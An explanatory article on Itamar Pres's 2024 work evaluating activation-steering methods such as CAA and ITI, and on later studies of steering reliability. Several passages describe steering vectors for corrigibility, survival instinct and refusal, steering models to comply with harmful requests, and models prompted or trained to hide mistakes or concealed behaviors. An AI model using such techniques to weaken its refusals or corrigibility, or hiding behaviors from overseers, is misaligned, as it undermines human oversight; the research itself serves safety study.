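# Itamar Pres on evaluating behavior-steering interventions in language models

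## Who is Itamar Pres, and what is activation steering?

Itamar Pres is a machine learning researcher and a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an output, and applies it to the safety of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some of his work is on activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining it. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers had been testing such methods poorly and that some work less well than earlier reports suggested.

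### Research career

Pres began doing research as a computer science undergraduate at the University of Michigan. In the summer of 2023 he joined MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which pairs people new to AI safety with experienced researchers. His mentor was the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and Pres says on his website that this was his start in the field. He studied how GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, retrieves facts. That October he joined Michigan's Language and Information Technologies Lab, where he worked with Andrew Lee and Professor Rada Mihalcea on toxic output and the personas that language models adopt.

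The steering paper came out of an internship at the Krueger AI Safety Lab, David Krueger's group at the University of Cambridge. Pres lists the internship in his CV as running from May to December 2024. The ERA Fellowship, a program for AI safety researchers, supported the work. In September 2024, during the internship, he also started working with Hidenori Tanaka's group at Harvard's Center for Brain Science. There he studied in-context learning, a model's ability to do a new task from the text in its prompt without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

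Pres received his bachelor's degree in January 2025 and went on to MIT, where he was still working with Jacob Andreas in mid-2026. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) lists MIT as the affiliation of Pres and all his coauthors, and *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges his graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. Both papers are about self-consistency, meaning that a model's answers to related inputs stand in the right relation to one another.

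### What preference training leaves in place

At Michigan, Pres was third author of *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which helps explain why anyone would want to act on a model's internals. Developers usually curb bad behavior through preference training. They collect pairs of answers, mark the better one in each pair, and adjust the model's weights until it gives the better kind more often. Lee, Bai and colleagues studied what this changes inside GPT-2 medium, a small model, when it is trained with a common algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO).

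First they looked for toxicity in the model before they trained it. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal numbers, to about 560,000 online comments labeled for toxicity. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe is a direction in the model's internal space, and the team found vectors with a similar direction among the model's weights. When active, these vectors made insults and obscenities more likely. Subtracting the probe's direction while the model wrote cut its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245 on 1,199 prompts chosen to draw out extremely toxic text. It also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

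Lee and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations, which lowered its toxicity score to 0.208. When they compared the weights before and after training, they found that the weights had barely changed and the toxic vectors were still there. Training had bypassed the capability for toxic output without removing it. Many tiny changes across the layers had added up to an offset that kept the model's internal state away from the region where the toxic vectors switch on.

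These measurements come from one small model and one behavior, although Pres lists the larger Llama 2 7B as a second model in the study. They fit a wider pattern of users finding ways around a model's safety training. Pres and colleagues open the 2024 steering paper with that pattern, citing the toxicity study among others, and use it to motivate steering, since operating directly on internal representations might control a model more robustly. In the toxicity study, subtracting one vector did nearly as much as training. But steering does not delete a capability either, because it leaves the weights that produce the behavior unchanged and works only while someone is applying it.

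### From activations to directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers per token. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron processes each token's vector separately. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

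A behavior might correspond to a direction in this space partly because of how the model scores candidate tokens. Each token has its own vector, and the model in effect multiplies the final vector by it, number by number, and sums the products. Adding a fixed vector to the final activation therefore shifts each token's score by a fixed amount. The score rises if the token's vector points the same way as the added vector and falls if it points the opposite way, so one addition can raise the scores of many related words together.

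That argument covers only the last step. A vector added at an earlier layer passes through all the later ones, so its effect has to be tested by experiment. Some of the evidence is encouraging. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, projected activations from Llama 2 7B Chat, a chatbot model from Meta, onto two dimensions. Examples of refusing a request and examples of complying with it formed visibly separate clusters at layer 10, but not at layer 9. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, found a less clear separation for truthfulness. True and false answers overlapped heavily in their plots, and a second direction, at right angles to the best one, still distinguished them better than chance. A single vector may therefore capture only part of a concept.

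### Contrastive Activation Addition

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues, starts from multiple-choice questions with two options. One option shows the target behavior and the other shows its opposite. The researchers feed the model each question twice, once with the letter of the matching answer at the end and once with the letter of the opposing answer, and record the activation at that letter. The steering vector v is the average difference:

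v = mean of (activation with the matching answer − activation with the opposing answer)

Suppose activations had only two numbers and there were three questions, with the differences (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1). The first numbers average to (2 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 2 and the second to (0 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0, so v = (2, 0). The first number is positive in all three differences, so it remains in the average. The second is positive for one question and negative for another, so it cancels out. This is why CAA uses hundreds of questions, whereas an earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts. Averaging also cancels out the trivial difference between the letters A and B, provided that each is the matching answer about half the time.

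To steer, the researchers add the vector to the activation h at a chosen layer, with a multiplier α that sets the strength:

steered activation = h + αv

With h = (1, 4) and α = 2, the example gives (5, 4). A negative multiplier pushes the activation away from the behavior, so α = −1 gives (−1, 4). Steering adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt, so it affects the whole answer.

Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by trying all of them. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the effect peaked around layer 13. They also found that setting the multiplier too high made the text worse. Producing a vector took less than five minutes on a single graphics processor, because the model only has to read the questions and none of its weights change.

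### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues built Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) specifically to make models more truthful. CAA adds one vector to the residual stream at one layer, while ITI makes smaller shifts in the outputs of selected attention heads across several layers.

To choose which attention heads to steer, Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They turned it into 5,918 pairs, each a question with a true or false answer. For every head, they trained a separate probe on that head's output to tell true answers from false ones. The probes for many heads did no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They steered only the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate.

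For each of these heads, ITI uses the direction that runs from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones. That is close to the averaging in CAA, with true and false statements in place of answer letters. The intervention is

steered head output = x + ασθ

where x is the head's ordinary output, θ is the truthful direction, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. Multiplying by σ fits the push to the head: one whose output varies widely gets a larger shift.

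A control experiment suggests that the gain comes from the direction of the shift, not just from disturbing the model. Li and colleagues scored answers on whether they were both true and informative. The original LLaMA 7B scored 30.5%. Shifting its heads in random directions gave 31.2%, and shifting them from the false average toward the true one gave 42.3%. The score includes informativeness because a model can avoid every falsehood by declining to answer. At higher strengths, the steered model did reply "I have no comment" more often.

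### Target behaviors and measurements

Besides truthfulness, corrigibility and myopia matter especially for the 2024 steering paper. In the steering papers, corrigibility means a model's willingness to accept correction and adjust its goals when people ask. A typical question is whether the model consents to speaking in more slang, as its developers would like. The corrigible answer is yes. Myopia is a focus on immediate reward at the expense of later consequences. One question is a choice between a cupcake now and a double portion in 30 minutes, and the myopic answer is the cupcake now. In both cases the researchers measure what a model writes about a hypothetical choice.

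The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a piece of text, is a finer measurement than the written answer. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole text is the product of these. Suppose a model gives the three words of "wait a year" the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.1, and its natural logarithm is about −2.30. Adding the three separate logarithms, −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, gives the same figure. Log-likelihoods of text are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means that the model gives the text a higher probability. If steering toward myopia halved the probability of "wait" to 0.25 and did not change the other two, the total would fall to about −3.00. Longer texts tend to have lower totals because they contain more tokens, so the informative comparison is between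 the same text with and without steering.

Researchers usually test steering with multiple-choice questions, comparing the probability of the behavior-matching answer with and without the vector. Panickssery and colleagues did this with 50 held-out questions per behavior and also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers on a ten-point scale. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the corrigibility vector raised the average probability from 0.64 to 0.91 and the average rating from 2.8 to 4.7. For truthfulness, Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, with two versions of GPT-3 trained to judge whether each answer was true and whether it was informative.

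## What did the 2024 paper argue, and what did its tests show?

Pres and colleagues argued that researchers had mostly judged steering by subjective demonstrations instead of objective measurements. They presented the paper at a workshop on foundation model interventions at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. They named four properties a good evaluation should have, built a test around them, and applied it to CAA and ITI. ITI clearly promoted truthful answers, while CAA had small or uneven effects.

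### Four properties of a good evaluation

First, an evaluation should resemble the situation in which people will use the model. Users mostly want free text from a chatbot, but many steering tests offer two lettered options. To show that this matters, Pres and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat to authorize a change to its programming that would make its tone more formal. Its system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, told it never to let users change it. With the corrigibility vector at double strength, the model accepted the change when the question came with lettered options. When they removed the options but kept the same content and vector, the model no longer gave the corrigible answer. One possible reason is that CAA takes its vector from the activations at an answer letter, so the vector may partly represent picking a letter.

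The second property is that the evaluation accounts for the model's confidence. A written answer is only one sample from many possible ones, so it can hide a large effect. In another demonstration, the system prompt told the model to be farsighted, the myopia vector pushed the other way, and the question offered a choice about a car. The steered model chose the long-term option, but at the deciding word it gave "latter" (long-term) and "immediate" (myopic) a probability of 0.39 each. None of the baseline model's top-ranked words was myopic. The vector therefore had a large effect even though the written answer suggested that steering had failed, and another run could have recorded a complete success.

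Third, the measurement should allow comparison across behaviors. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, steered GPT-2 XL toward weddings and checked its output for wedding-related words. At the best layer, more than 90% of steered completions contained one, against about 2% without steering. They also measured perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, on sentences about weddings. Both results are clear for weddings, but there is no such word list for corrigibility. For toxicity and sentiment, Turner and colleagues used two other classifiers, each with its own scale, so we cannot tell from these figures whether steering works better on weddings or on toxicity.

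The last property is an informative baseline. In the multiple-choice tests of Panickssery and colleagues, the hallucination vector raised the average probability the model gave to the hallucinated answer from 0.81 to 0.90, and the survival-instinct vector raised the probability of the matching answer from 0.34 to 0.62. The second vector moved the model about three times as far, but the first would look stronger if only the steered scores were reported.

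The paper's abstract is too sweeping when it describes these properties as missing from current evaluations. The original CAA and ITI papers both reported scores for the unsteered model and tested free-form answers. Li and colleagues also compared the probabilities of candidate answers. The 2024 paper's new contribution was a single test designed to meet all four requirements.

### From log-likelihoods to a score

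The test starts from a set of prompts, each with a prewritten positive and negative continuation. The researchers record the log-likelihood the steered model assigns to each continuation, without having it generate any text, then do the same with the baseline model. They renormalize each model's log-likelihoods separately.

The researchers next rank the continuations by difficulty. A positive continuation is hard if the baseline model is unlikely to produce it, and a negative one is hard if the baseline is likely to produce it, because steering then has the most to overcome. The score consists of the average rise in the likelihood of the positive continuations and the average fall in the likelihood of the negative ones. They calculate both for the hardest 25%, 50% and 75% of continuations. A value above zero for either means that steering worked as intended.

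Here is an invented example with four continuations of each kind. The figures are average log-likelihoods per token, so the length of the text does not matter.

| Difficulty | Positive, baseline | Positive, steered | Negative, baseline | Negative, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | −1.6 | −1.5 | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| Second | −1.4 | −1.3 | −1.5 | −1.55 |
| Third | −1.2 | −1.15 | −1.7 | −1.75 |
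| Easiest | −1.0 | −0.95 | −1.9 | −1.9 |

The example renormalizes by subtracting a reference point, a step that the paper does not specify. The reference point here is the median of each model's eight values, which is −1.45 for both models. Relative to that median, the hardest positive continuation rises by 0.10, from −0.15 to −0.05, and the hardest negative one falls by 0.10, from 0.15 to 0.05. There are four continuations of each kind, so the hardest 25% is one of each, and the score is (0.10, 0.10).

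At 50%, the two positive continuations each rise by 0.10, while the negative ones fall by 0.10 and 0.05. The score is therefore (0.10, 0.075). At 75%, it is about (0.083, 0.067).

Small changes per token add up. Over a continuation of 20 tokens, a rise of 0.10 per token adds 2 to the total log-likelihood, which makes the text about 7.4 times as probable. The text may still be very improbable, since an average of −1.5 per token gives a total of −30. The score therefore measures a change in tendency, and a good score does not guarantee that the model would ever write that answer.

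### Results for ITI and CAA

Pres and colleagues ran the test on Llama 2 7B Chat with three datasets of 50 prompts, covering truthfulness, corrigibility and myopia. GPT-4 wrote the continuations. For CAA, they added each vector at layer 13 with a multiplier of 2. For ITI, they used Li and colleagues' published version of the model, which has the intervention built in. ITI adds the same shift every time, so a developer can store it in the model's bias terms, the constants that the layers add to their results.

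For the hardest 25% of continuations, the scores were:

| Intervention | Tested on | Rise in positive continuations | Fall in negative continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, hallucination vector | Truthfulness | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, sycophancy vector | Truthfulness | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CAA, corrigibility vector | Corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, myopia vector | Myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |

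Only ITI moved both kinds of continuation by a similar and relatively large amount. The hallucination vector did not clearly make untruthful sentences more likely. The corrigibility vector made the noncorrigible answers less likely without making the corrigible ones more likely, and even that decrease nearly vanished when the test included easier cases, with a score of (−0.01, 0.003) at 75%. The myopia vector was more consistent, scoring (−0.03, 0.05) at both 50% and 75%, but it made both the myopic and the farsighted answers less likely.

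A question with two options can hardly reveal this last pattern, because the probabilities of the two letters add up to nearly 1 and so cannot both fall by much. In free text, both prepared answers can lose probability to other things the model might write. The myopic continuations became less likely, but the farsighted ones fell by more, so the result would have looked like a success in a forced choice between the two.

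This is why Pres and colleagues report promotion and suppression separately. Someone trying to reduce toxicity may mainly want to make toxic text less likely, and a vector that only suppresses would do that. For corrigibility, making one refusal unlikely is less useful if the model then refuses in other words. On his website, Pres lists the neglect of this distinction among the paper's main criticisms of earlier work.

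By one measure, the CAA vectors did shift the model's relative preferences in the intended direction, but only slightly. Adding the two scores in each pair gives the change in the gap between positive and negative continuations, and under simple subtraction the reference point cancels out of that sum. On the hardest quarter, the gap moved in the intended direction by 0.03 for both corrigibility and myopia. For ITI it moved by 0.16.

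### Weak points in the tests

The two motivating demonstrations each rest on a single prompt. The corrigibility one compares sampled answers, so another sample could have reversed the result, as in the car example. Panickssery and colleagues had also published a free-form answer to the same question about a formal tone, in which the model authorized the change when the corrigibility vector was doubled. They mention no hostile system prompt for that example, so the open format alone may not explain the later failure.

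The hostile prompt may matter a lot. In multiple-choice tests on the larger Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues found that the corrigibility vector raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 without a system prompt, but only from 0.53 to 0.59 with a prompt against being corrigible. The demonstration still shows that success in one format can fail to carry over to another, though not how often this happens.

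The pipeline also falls short of its own first requirement. It scores sentences written by GPT-4, which may differ from anything Llama 2 would write. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it less serious because they compare the same text before and after steering. That comparison does remove any constant penalty for unfamiliar wording. But steering might affect the model's own phrasing more than it affects GPT-4's, and the test would miss the difference. The authors also concede that they do not fully account for the distribution over next tokens and may overlook cases where only the top token shows the behavior.

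For sycophancy, Pres and colleagues tested whether the sycophancy vector changed the likelihood of truthful and hallucinated sentences. This followed up a suggestion by Panickssery and colleagues that more sycophancy might mean less truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, Panickssery and colleagues had found that adding the vector to Llama 2 7B Chat lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.05, and subtracting it raised that probability by 0.01. They called the effect small and asked for more investigation. The near-zero scores that Pres and colleagues reported concern this possible side effect, not whether the vector makes a model agree with its user, which is the target behavior.

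Several of the scores are also so small that they could be noise. The results table has no error bars, and a quarter of 50 prompts is only about a dozen continuations of each kind. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Daniel Tan and colleagues had criticized earlier steering papers for leaving out error bars, warning that this could lead to overoptimistic claims, but here it also makes the pessimistic claims uncertain.

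Sorting by difficulty could itself add a small bias. Suppose an intervention doesn't steer toward either kind of answer and only moves all eight baseline values in the invented example a tenth of the way toward −1.45. The hardest positive continuation would rise from −1.6 to −1.585, and the hardest negative one would fall from −1.3 to −1.315. The score would be (0.015, 0.015), about the size of the sycophancy result, even though the intervention only flattens differences. Testing a random vector of the same strength, like the random directions Li and colleagues used for ITI, would help separate this effect from real steering.

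The unspecified renormalization matters especially for the myopia score, which the authors attribute to a fall in the likelihood of all the samples. Under the subtraction in the example, a perfectly even fall would not show up in the score, because the reference point would fall too. The reported numbers are therefore hard to translate into changes in probability.

### Less effective than previously reported?

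The paper's results table gives changes in renormalized log-likelihood, while Panickssery and colleagues had reported the probabilities of answer letters and ratings by GPT-4. The table neither uses the earlier scale nor puts both sets of results on a common one, as one ideally would before saying that a method works less well than reported.

Those ratings came from open-ended tests, so the earlier evidence for CAA included more than multiple-choice results. For most behaviors, Panickssery and colleagues took held-out questions and removed the answer options; for sycophancy, they wrote new questions by hand. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the average myopia rating, out of 10, was 1.65 without steering, 4.38 with the vector added and 0.20 with it subtracted. The sycophancy rating rose from 0.58 to 1.26 when they added its vector.

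Other behaviors responded less well. Adding the vector left the refusal rating unchanged at 4.62. Adding it raised the rating for coordination with other AI systems from 0.26 to 0.94, but subtracting it also raised that rating, to 0.58. These figures don't fully support the paper's claim that steering moved all seven behaviors in the right direction.

The same experiments show that multiple-choice tests can understate a method's effect. In the 7B model, adding the myopia vector slightly lowered the probability of the myopic letter, from 0.75 to 0.73, even though the free-form answers became much more myopic. Similarly, when Li and colleagues applied ITI to Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score for true and informative answers doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%, while multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. These results strengthen the argument for testing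 a model in the format in which it will be used, but they also count against assuming that multiple-choice tests exaggerate success.

For myopia, the old and new results seem to conflict. GPT-4 judged the steered answers far more myopic, but the likelihood test found that steering made the prepared myopic answers less probable. Both results can be true if the steered model's myopic answers are worded differently from those GPT-4 wrote. The likelihood test also used stronger steering, with a multiplier of 2 instead of the 1 used for the ratings. Panickssery and colleagues had found that large multipliers degrade the text, and steering that disrupts the model could make sensible answers less probable, whether myopic or not.

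Neither measurement is clearly better. GPT-4 rated text that the steered model had written, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings can shift with the wording of the instructions. They checked a sample by hand and found good agreement. The likelihood test needs no judge and detects changes too small to alter a written answer, but it covers only answers prepared in advance.

Some of the earlier claims did need correcting. Alex Turner, a coauthor of the CAA paper, wrote in the post *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions* that both Llama 2 models did "extremely well" on free-form answers, as judged by the chatbot Claude 2. He counted the improvement on TruthfulQA from subtracting the sycophancy vector as further evidence that the vectors generalize. That improvement was only 0.01 to 0.02 in the CAA paper, and the new test showed almost no effect on truthfulness.

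The 2024 results showed that, in one 7-billion-parameter model, doubled CAA vectors did little to raise the probability of particular answers that GPT-4 had written. They do not establish that CAA fails to change what the model writes, and they give no reason to doubt ITI, which did well. Pres summarizes the paper more broadly on his website, saying that results for such interventions are "often overstated." *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs*, a blog post on research at Krueger's lab and University College London, goes further and calls many steering methods unreliable. That claim needs evidence from more methods and models than the 2024 paper tested.

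## Has later research supported the critique of steering?

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the main advice of Pres and colleagues to test steering on free text. Multiple-choice results often don't hold for free text, though they can understate an effect as well as exaggerate it. The paper's finding about CAA now seems to apply more narrowly, because vectors built from free text can change corrigibility and myopia a great deal. Other researchers have also held steering to a harder test than the 2024 paper did, by comparing it with telling the model what to do.

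### Doubts in 2024

Tan and colleagues had raised doubts about CAA earlier in 2024. They found that its effect varied widely between inputs and that it failed to steer many behaviors at any layer or strength they tried. For some concepts, the vector pushed the model away from the intended behavior. Pres and colleagues blamed such inconsistent results largely on the lack of a well-defined way to test steering. That can only be part of the explanation, since Tan and colleagues found the variation within a single type of test.

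In the blog post from Krueger's lab and University College London, the authors, who thank Pres for his feedback, also warned that steering makes models worse in general. They cited a test by Cooper Stickland and colleagues in which steering sometimes hurt answers to complex questions as much as halving the computation used to train the model. But vectors that worked in the setting where they were built tended to work elsewhere, so the authors thought steering might suit particular uses, such as refusal.

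### From multiple choice to free text

Refusal turned out to be a poor example, at least for CAA. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied the published CAA vectors for three behaviors to Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat. Three language models scored 918 free-text answers. On a sample of 180 answers, their scores agreed closely with human scores (a correlation of 0.93). The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

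| Vector | Multiple choice | Change in free-text score |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Gain | +1.60 (0.84 to 2.44) |
| Refusal | Large gain | −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18) |
| Sycophancy | No gain | +1.11 (0.57 to 1.75) |

A developer who relied on the multiple-choice test would have kept the refusal vector, which had no measurable effect in free text, and discarded the sycophancy vector, which did work there. Both free-text results fit the ratings that Panickssery and colleagues had published with the method.

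Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat and three newer models of similar size. Raj chose the steering layer and strength using one set of multiple-choice questions, then kept them fixed while testing 24 free-text prompts for each of three behaviors. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 4, with no indication of which came from a steered model.

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
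|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering changed as intended in both directions. Subtracting the refusal vector made models refuse less, but adding it did not make them refuse more. Hallucination rose whether Raj added or subtracted its vector, which looks more like general disruption of the model than control over the behavior. Nobody checked this judge against human ratings, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

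The refusal result is an example of the gap Pres and colleagues had stressed between promoting a behavior and suppressing one. They had found such a gap themselves when they subtracted the hallucination vector. On the harder half of their continuations, the score was 0.07 for suppressing hallucinated answers but only 0.02 for promoting truthful ones. They counted this as a success for CAA.

Im and Li's *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) seems at first to conflict with these findings, because its ranking of methods largely carried over from multiple choice to free text. Im and Li compared four ways of computing a steering vector for Llama 2 7B Chat on seven behaviors. CAA's averaging came first on all seven in multiple choice. In free text, it came first on four and second on the other three.

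A steering method can rank first in both multiple-choice and free-text tests yet have almost no effect on free text. For refusal, the average probability of the matching letter was 23% with the CAA vector subtracted and 88% with it added, a difference of about 64 percentage points, compared with about 30 points for the next best method. In free text, the same comparison gave a difference of 0.4 on a ten-point scale for CAA and none for the other method. The size of the multiple-choice effect also did not predict the size of the free-text effect. For the tendency to take one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, CAA's multiple-choice difference was only 33 points, but its free-text difference was 2.66 on the ten-point scale.

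These sizes aren't strictly comparable, because Im and Li allowed stronger steering in the multiple-choice test and built new vectors for the free-text one. The free-text figures are also differences between adding and subtracting the vector, so on their own they don't show whether the vector promotes a behavior or suppresses it. CAA's first place doesn't contradict ITI's good result in 2024, because Im and Li's version of ITI adds a single vector to the residual stream instead of adjusting selected attention heads, and they did not test truthfulness.

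### Vectors built from letters and vectors built from text

One reason for the gap may be that researchers usually build CAA vectors from answer letters. Gao and colleagues tested this on judgments of whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a situation. They built vectors with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then changed what the letters stood for, so that in one version A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. Steering still shifted the model's preference between the old letters by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, but its preference between the intended meanings moved slightly the wrong way, by −0.33. When they took the vector from a point before the answer options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98%.

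The finding does not apply directly to the published CAA vectors. Gao and colleagues used a fixed assignment of letters to answers when building their vectors, whereas the original datasets balance the letters, which should cancel most of the letter effect. On another dataset, about whether actions are good or bad, the vectors followed the meaning rather than the letters.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, where they built the vectors differently. They had models write free-text answers under two instructions, one asking for the behavior and one for its opposite. They then removed the instructions, averaged the activations over each whole answer, and took the difference between the two sets. They threw out any setting in which four or more of 32 answers were not fluent. The table gives the average score on new prompts, from 0 to 1, without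 steering and with steering at the best layer.

| Model | Corrigibility | Myopia |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 → 0.97 | 0.33 → 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 → 1.00 | 0.30 → 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.38 → 0.99 | 0.39 → 1.00 |

These are the two behaviors that Pres and colleagues could not promote with CAA. The models differ, a single language model did the scoring, and there were only 32 test prompts. But the changes are so large that the weak 2024 results were probably due partly to building the vectors from multiple-choice questions. The same procedure had less effect on Qwen's survival instinct, raising its score only from 0.39 to 0.45.

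### Prompting as the baseline

The 2024 paper uses the unsteered model as its baseline, which shows whether steering has any effect. But a steering vector can easily beat the unsteered model and still do worse than a one-sentence instruction in the prompt. Developers can write such an instruction without access to the model's activations or a search for the right layer and strength.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer. The model had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any 0 makes the final score 0, so an answer that ignores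 the request and discusses only the bridge gets 0.

Prompting beat every other method, followed by finetuning, which trains the model further on examples. Among the methods that act on activations, only a new one that learns its vector by training came close. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many separate features researchers had hoped to steer with, did worse than a simple difference of averages.

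Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut that last result. When they used labeled data to choose and label the features, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of finetuning that uses less compute. Finetuning had scored below prompting, so sparse autoencoders still trail prompting, but by less than before.

How much prompting wins by depends on how specific the request is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested targets at three levels of detail, covering personality, sentiment and language style. They used a similar combined score, from 0 to 4. For Gemma 2 9B, the averages over the three areas were:

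| Target | Example | Instruction in the prompt | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad aim | Show enthusiasm | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| Manner | Use celebratory emphasis | 3.21 | 2.85 |
| Exact wording | Use the word "hooray" | 3.12 | 0.09 |

On one model, steering matched a plain instruction on broad aims but failed almost completely on exact wording. On the other two models, prompts with three examples beat steering even on broad aims. Corrigibility and honesty are broad aims, so steering's poor results on the specific concepts in AxBench may be weak evidence of how well it would control the behaviors that safety researchers most want to control.

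### Comparing behaviors and side effects

Pres and colleagues wanted one scale for comparing different behaviors. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) went further in *SteeringSafety* and measured what else steering changes in a model. They applied five steering methods to three small models, trying to reduce hallucination, reduce bias, or make the model comply with harmful requests. They then tested each steered model on 17 datasets covering subjects from reasoning to political views.

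They measure side effects with "entanglement", the square root of the average squared change in score on the datasets outside the target. If three of these scores stay the same and a fourth moves by 20 points, the entanglement is √(400/4) = 10. Improvements count as well as damage, since both are unintended.

All the methods had substantial side effects, and social behaviors such as sycophancy were among the most affected. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. Applying the vector only to prompts that seemed to call for it usually reduced the side effects but did not remove them.

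CAA did badly at getting models to comply with harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, its ratio of intended effect to side effects was 0.87, while another method that also starts from a difference of averages scored 6.50. One difference is that the other method removes the direction from the activations across the whole network, while CAA adds a vector at one layer. A weak result for CAA is therefore weak evidence about steering in general.

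Raj counted a steering setting as passing if it still worked on new questions and lowered accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a set limit. With a limit of three percentage points, 40 of 55 settings passed, compared with 9 of 24 under a one-point limit. The settings tested under the three-point limit also lowered accuracy on written math problems, which the limit did not cover, by an average of 10 points, although only 14 of 56 showed a clear drop individually.

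Im and Li also found that adding the CAA vector lowered the average probability of the corrigible answer by 44 percentage points on questions where the unsteered model already preferred that answer. CAA still looked good overall because it helped so much on the other questions. The 2024 paper's scoring would tend to miss this damage because it always leaves out the easiest quarter of the continuations, where the damage would show up.

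### Probabilities or judges?

Later researchers mostly did not adopt the likelihood test, and none of the studies here uses the likelihood of prewritten free-text answers as its main measure. Researchers still measure probabilities in multiple-choice questions, and Gao and colleagues score short answer labels by log-likelihood. For free text, researchers use language models as judges.

Judges read what the steered model writes, so they can notice when it stops answering the question. In Raj's tests, Llama 3.1 sometimes never finished its answer, a failure that a score for prepared text cannot detect. But judges can also mistake one failure for another, for example by scoring nonsense as hallucination, which is why Hundia and colleagues added their fluency filter.

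Judging only one answer per prompt also misses the model's confidence, as Pres and colleagues warned. Raj had the models always pick the most probable next token. In the 2024 car example, where two opposite words were tied, that procedure would have recorded either a complete failure or a complete success. Sampling many answers to each prompt and judging them all would capture much of the missing information, but it would take more computation.

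### The case for steering

The best evidence for steering comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They used system prompts to tell Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than most steering studies use, to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive of people in distress. They then tried to restore honesty and compassion by steering. They repeated the experiments on Qwen3.6 27B.

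Two of their methods steer only when steering seems necessary. A classifier sets a threshold m along the honesty direction. If a token's activation has a position ρ below m, one method moves it by 2α(m − ρ) along that direction; otherwise, it leaves the activation alone. With m = 1, ρ = −2 and α = 1, the activation moves by 6 and lands at 4, as far above the threshold as it started below.

At the best layers, honesty scores reached about 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion scores about 71 to 78, with coherence between 87 and 95. The improvement lasted through conversations of five turns for honesty and ten for compassion. Adding a fixed vector everywhere, as CAA does, also restored both traits, but it made the model more repetitive and lowered its scores on general tests. The selective methods did less damage, although one still lowered Llama's general performance when steering toward honesty.

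The same honesty vector worked in situations it was not built for. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, it raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. In a version of the game *Among Us*, steering the two impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to as much as 95%. The vector also helped an automated investigator find behaviors that researchers had trained models to have and to conceal, with a success rate of about 80% to 90%, compared with about 40% using an earlier honesty-steering tool.

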